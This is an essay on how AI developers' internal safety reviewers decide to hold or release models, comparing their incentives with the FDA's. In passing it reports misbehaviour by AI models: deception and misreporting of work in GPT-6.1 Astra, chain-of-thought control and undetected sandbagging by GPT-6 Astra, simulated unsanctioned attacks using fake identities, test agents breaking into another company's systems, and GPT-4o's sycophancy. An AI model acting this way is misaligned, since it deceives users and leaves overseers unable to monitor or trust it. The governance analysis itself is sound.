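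In August 2026 OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the model had critical cyber capabilities. The company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Doubt was enough to slow the work, so the burden of proof lay with those who wanted to continue. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model specifically over cyber risks. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown.

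Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model was more deceptive in tests than GPT-6 Astra and sometimes misdescribed what it had done, according to Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy but fell short on staying within its authorised task and on telling users about its work. In Kobie (2026), *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Jain describes a trade-off between these qualities, because a developer also wants a model to keep working when a task gets difficult.

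Management probably made this decision, using evidence from the safety staff. Press accounts attribute it to OpenAI without naming a person or committee. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, for example, Ray (2026) reports only that the company confirmed the decision and that Jain explained why. OpenAI's published rules give the final say to the chief executive or a designee, not the internal advisory group. If the nonprofit's committee had halted the launch, OpenAI would have had some reason to say so, to show regulators that the committee had real power. But the committee may have privately asked for the decision. Jain's role is also ambiguous, because the head of a safety department is partly a reviewer and partly a manager.

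Users lost relatively little when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and they missed only the improvements. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that the older model had problems too. On the day news of the cancellation broke, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. In some of them it created fake identities to deceive software developers. OpenAI held back one flawed model while another stayed on the market, which resembles Tetlock and Boettger's finding that accountable people tolerate less risk from a drug that is not yet on sale. However, GPT-6.1 had also done worse than its predecessor in OpenAI's own tests of honesty.

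Jackson gave OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" for the decision but thought that no private company should make it. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI received this praise and these complaints before anyone outside the company could check whether the decision was right.

In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It released smaller versions first and the full one about nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The fear now looks exaggerated, but OpenAI could learn this at little risk only because it had released the model in stages. Limited releases can serve a similar purpose today. Kobie mentions that Anthropic offered Claude Mythos only to approved organisations, and OpenAI began GPT-5.6 with a small preview at the government's request.

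### Testers' doubts about GPT-4o

OpenAI overrode its testers' doubts when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The update made the model *sycophantic*, or too agreeable. It flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI gave its own account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The formal tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update had liked it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the favourable results over the testers' impression, which they couldn't measure, and later called this "the wrong call".

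OpenAI's testers had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and the company had no test for it before launch. Like the engineers before the Challenger launch, the testers had a worry but no data to quantify it. OpenAI accepted the blame as a company and did not name the person who made the decision. The testers escaped blame because OpenAI disclosed their doubts, which it might not have done if it had first persuaded the testers to withdraw them.

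OpenAI then promised to approve each model's behaviour explicitly before launch. It also said that problems such as deception could block a release even if users liked the model. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 is consistent with that promise.

### Releasing a model that was harder to monitor

OpenAI does not mention any reviewer objecting to GPT-6 Astra, but it released the model with a weakness that might have led a stricter reviewer to block it. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes down while working on a task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling this text, and less likely to put anything incriminating in it. When testers told the model to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected.

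OpenAI argued that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring. In other tests, the new model was better at respecting security boundaries. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI also added monitoring to all outside use in which the model can operate tools. This monitoring takes significant computing power.

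This is a reasonable case for release, but the two sets of findings are not independent. A model might receive fewer flags because it behaves better or because it hides its misbehaviour better. A reviewer who could demand proof of safety might have refused release because of that uncertainty, while one who had to prove danger would have had little evidence. The AI Security Institute's later results make such a refusal look more defensible, but they also came from simulations, and the model often seemed to detect that it was in one.

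### Reviews that did not happen

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, once shared a Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve important models before release. In 2024 Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India, through its Bing search engine, without the board's approval. Roose's source was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, who said that the board then did nothing to stop a wider launch. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that they had and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

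The second dispute is about GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo said that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. The news site Piedmont Exedra reports that David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert hired by Musk's side, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Molo had asked Schizer to assume the facts he was commenting on, so his testimony is not evidence that they were true.

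Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that Altman had told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo didn't need to go to the safety board. When Murati checked, the company's top lawyer denied having said so. This account is consistent with either a lie or a misunderstanding.

These episodes show that under approval rules, a reviewer's silence stops a release only if the people who control the launch wait for an answer. Management can avoid waiting by deciding that the rules don't cover a model, which it may sincerely believe about a modest upgrade. A reviewer who never saw the file can hardly be blamed for approving it, so management takes all the blame if the release goes wrong. But if Kokotajlo's account of the Bing case is right, the Deployment Safety Board had less of an excuse once it knew about the tests.

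Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified at the trial that the company had become more focused on commercial products and had dissolved her team at the end of 2024. She could have looked for another job there but chose to leave. Natasha McCauley, a director when the board fired Altman in November 2023, testified that the directors had doubted that they could trust what he told them. Altman soon returned, and McCauley resigned. Neither woman lost her position over a particular release, but a reviewer at OpenAI could conclude that opposing management is risky.

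### "Not required"

Staff advice can set a default even without a written rule. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's incident responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to an evaluation the company was running, but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. In July, agents from OpenAI's tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

The evaluation was not a product release, and the responders may not have understood what the agents were doing. Still, their wording implies that the work would continue unless somebody found a reason to stop it. Six weeks later, OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because it could not rule out danger. The company had applied opposite burdens of proof in one summer, and the break-in is a likely reason for the change. Not For Private Gain criticizes the company and asks what the nonprofit's committee knew, while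 the responders remain anonymous.

### An outside reviewer without a veto

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review in October 2026 of part of Anthropic's Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

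METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it, which a reviewer can't do with a simple yes or no. If METR had held an approval right, the same findings could have led it to approve because the current risk seemed low, or to refuse because it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The lack of a veto probably made it easier for METR to be candid. Nobody could accuse it of blocking an Anthropic launch, and its reputation depends partly on finding faults that the company missed, which is the incentive Fox and Van Weelden recommend for overseers. But a harsh reviewer might fear losing access to the next model. Access mattered here because Anthropic showed METR examples that it had withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

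### How AI reviewers' incentives differ from the FDA's

Reviewers at AI developers face different pressures from those at the FDA.

| | FDA reviewer | Reviewer inside an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | The government | The developer |
| Shares in the company under review | Ethics rules generally forbid them | Staff often own them |
| Source of evidence | The applicant, under legal standards | Colleagues, mostly under company rules |
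| Who loses revenue during a delay | The applicant | The reviewer's own employer |
| Rivals during a delay | Often held back by patents and their own reviews | May launch the same week |
| Tracing harm to the product | Often possible, through doctors' reports | Easy for some harms, very hard for others |

Share ownership gives a reviewer some reason to fear a disaster, but only for its effect on the share price. Suppose a reviewer owns shares worth $1 million, and a delay would lower their value by 1% ($10,000) and a disaster by 30% ($300,000). A reviewer who thought only about the shares would release any model with less than about a 3.3% chance of disaster. If the disaster also did nine times as much harm to outsiders as to shareholders, and a delay cost outsiders nothing, the right threshold would be about 0.33%. The incentive may be especially strong now, since OpenAI and Anthropic were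 preparing to sell shares to the public in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

OpenAI's nonprofit committee is only slightly more insulated from these pressures than an ordinary employee. According to Not For Private Gain, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the board of the business in September 2026. Two directors who had recently joined both boards ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff to help it oversee the business. The committee therefore must rely on OpenAI's employees to tell it what to worry about. FDA reviewers also depend on evidence from the companies they regulate, but they have full-time colleagues to check it and can refuse an incomplete application.

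Competition makes delay more expensive for an AI developer. If a reviewer holds a model for a month, the developer may lose customers in that time. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models in the same week that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In August, OpenAI had slowed some of its work days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down.

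Rival models can make a wrongful hold less harmful to the public, because most people waiting for an AI model can use a similar one, while a patient waiting for the only drug that treats a disease has nothing else to take. Rival models also reduce the benefit of a correct hold, because some users will turn to another model that may be just as dangerous. A developer will notice the lost customers more than either of these effects, so competition can push its reviewers towards release even when the public loses little from a delay.

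The harm from a wrongful release is harder to compare. Doctors usually know which drug a patient took, while the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. If a chatbot makes millions of people slightly more gullible, perhaps nobody will prove it. But AI companies can keep detailed records, and some harms can be traced to a particular product. O'Brien mentions a California couple who sued OpenAI after their teenage son, who had spent long periods talking to ChatGPT, killed himself. Reviewers who worry about blame may therefore pay more attention to dramatic incidents with clear records than to slow damage across many users.

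### The best case for caution

Someone who expects AI reviewers to be too cautious can argue that holding back a model has drawn surprisingly little criticism so far. Kolter's committee met no pushback, and OpenAI won praise for cancelling GPT-6.1. A reviewer can also cause a delay by asking for more data, a request that sounds responsible and accuses nobody. FDA commissioners remembered Congress attacking their approvals far more often than their delays, but FDA officials seldom received public credit for an ordinary delay.

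Reviewers may also care more about the opinion of other safety researchers than about the chief executive's. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many people at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back. A reviewer who approves a launch when close colleagues hold these views risks their contempt if it goes wrong.

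The employees may be right, and may know about failures the public has not seen, so their fears alone are not evidence of excessive caution. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter, and "many" could mean a large or small share of the staff.

### The best case for deference

The opposing argument starts from known disagreements between reviewers and management. OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, and Microsoft tested GPT-4 without waiting for the safety board. There is no comparable public case of a reviewer inside a company stopping a launch that management still openly wanted. Management either announced each known hold itself or, in Kolter's account, did not resist it.

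A reviewer who wants to keep a good relationship with management has good reason to ask for a short delay when the product team is also nervous, and to stay quiet when the chief executive has promised customers a launch. The reviewer would then have held several releases without ever testing whether they could stop one that management wanted. The reviewer's salary, shares and access to information all encourage this behavior, and none depends on whether the formal rule requires approval or permits a veto.

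A defender of the reviewers could reply that a good review process seldom needs a confrontation. If management knows that the committee will object to a dangerous model, it may fix the model before the committee sees it, so the veto would work without being used. Nzelibe and Stephenson make the related point that presidents have less to fear from a failure if they have asked Congress first. Management that wants this protection has some reason to listen to its reviewers before they object.

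### What secrecy and small numbers hide

Secrecy can make reviewers look weaker or more cooperative than they are. If a reviewer persuades the chief executive to cancel a launch, the company can announce the decision as its own. Nobody has a reason to investigate when the reviewer gives in and nothing goes wrong. Outsiders learn about disagreements mostly from disasters, lawsuits and former employees, which over-represent cases in which management got its way. This biases the evidence for the deference argument. The evidence for the caution argument is also biased, because companies have more reason to publicise a hold that makes them look responsible.

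The numbers are also too small to establish how reviewers usually behave. If OpenAI's committee had reviewed 20 launches by the time Kolter testified (the real number is not public), two formal delays would be a rate of 10%. Even if those launches were a random sample, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. The count also leaves out the many informal delays.

Results are no more helpful than counts. If a reviewer let through 30 models and none caused a disaster, that would not show that the reviewer had good judgement, because there would be about a one-in-five chance of no disaster even if every model had carried a 5% risk. Nobody can observe the harm that GPT-6.1 would have caused, either. OpenAI plans to build later models on the same base, and these may show how hard the faults were to fix, but not what would have happened in October.

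OpenAI could make its reviewers' conduct easier to judge without publishing anything dangerous. It could report how many launches the committee reviewed, how often it asked for a delay or more data, how long each delay lasted and whether management had already wanted the delay. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee had used its authority. The group wanted this included in the annual report on OpenAI's mission that the restructuring agreements require the company to publish.
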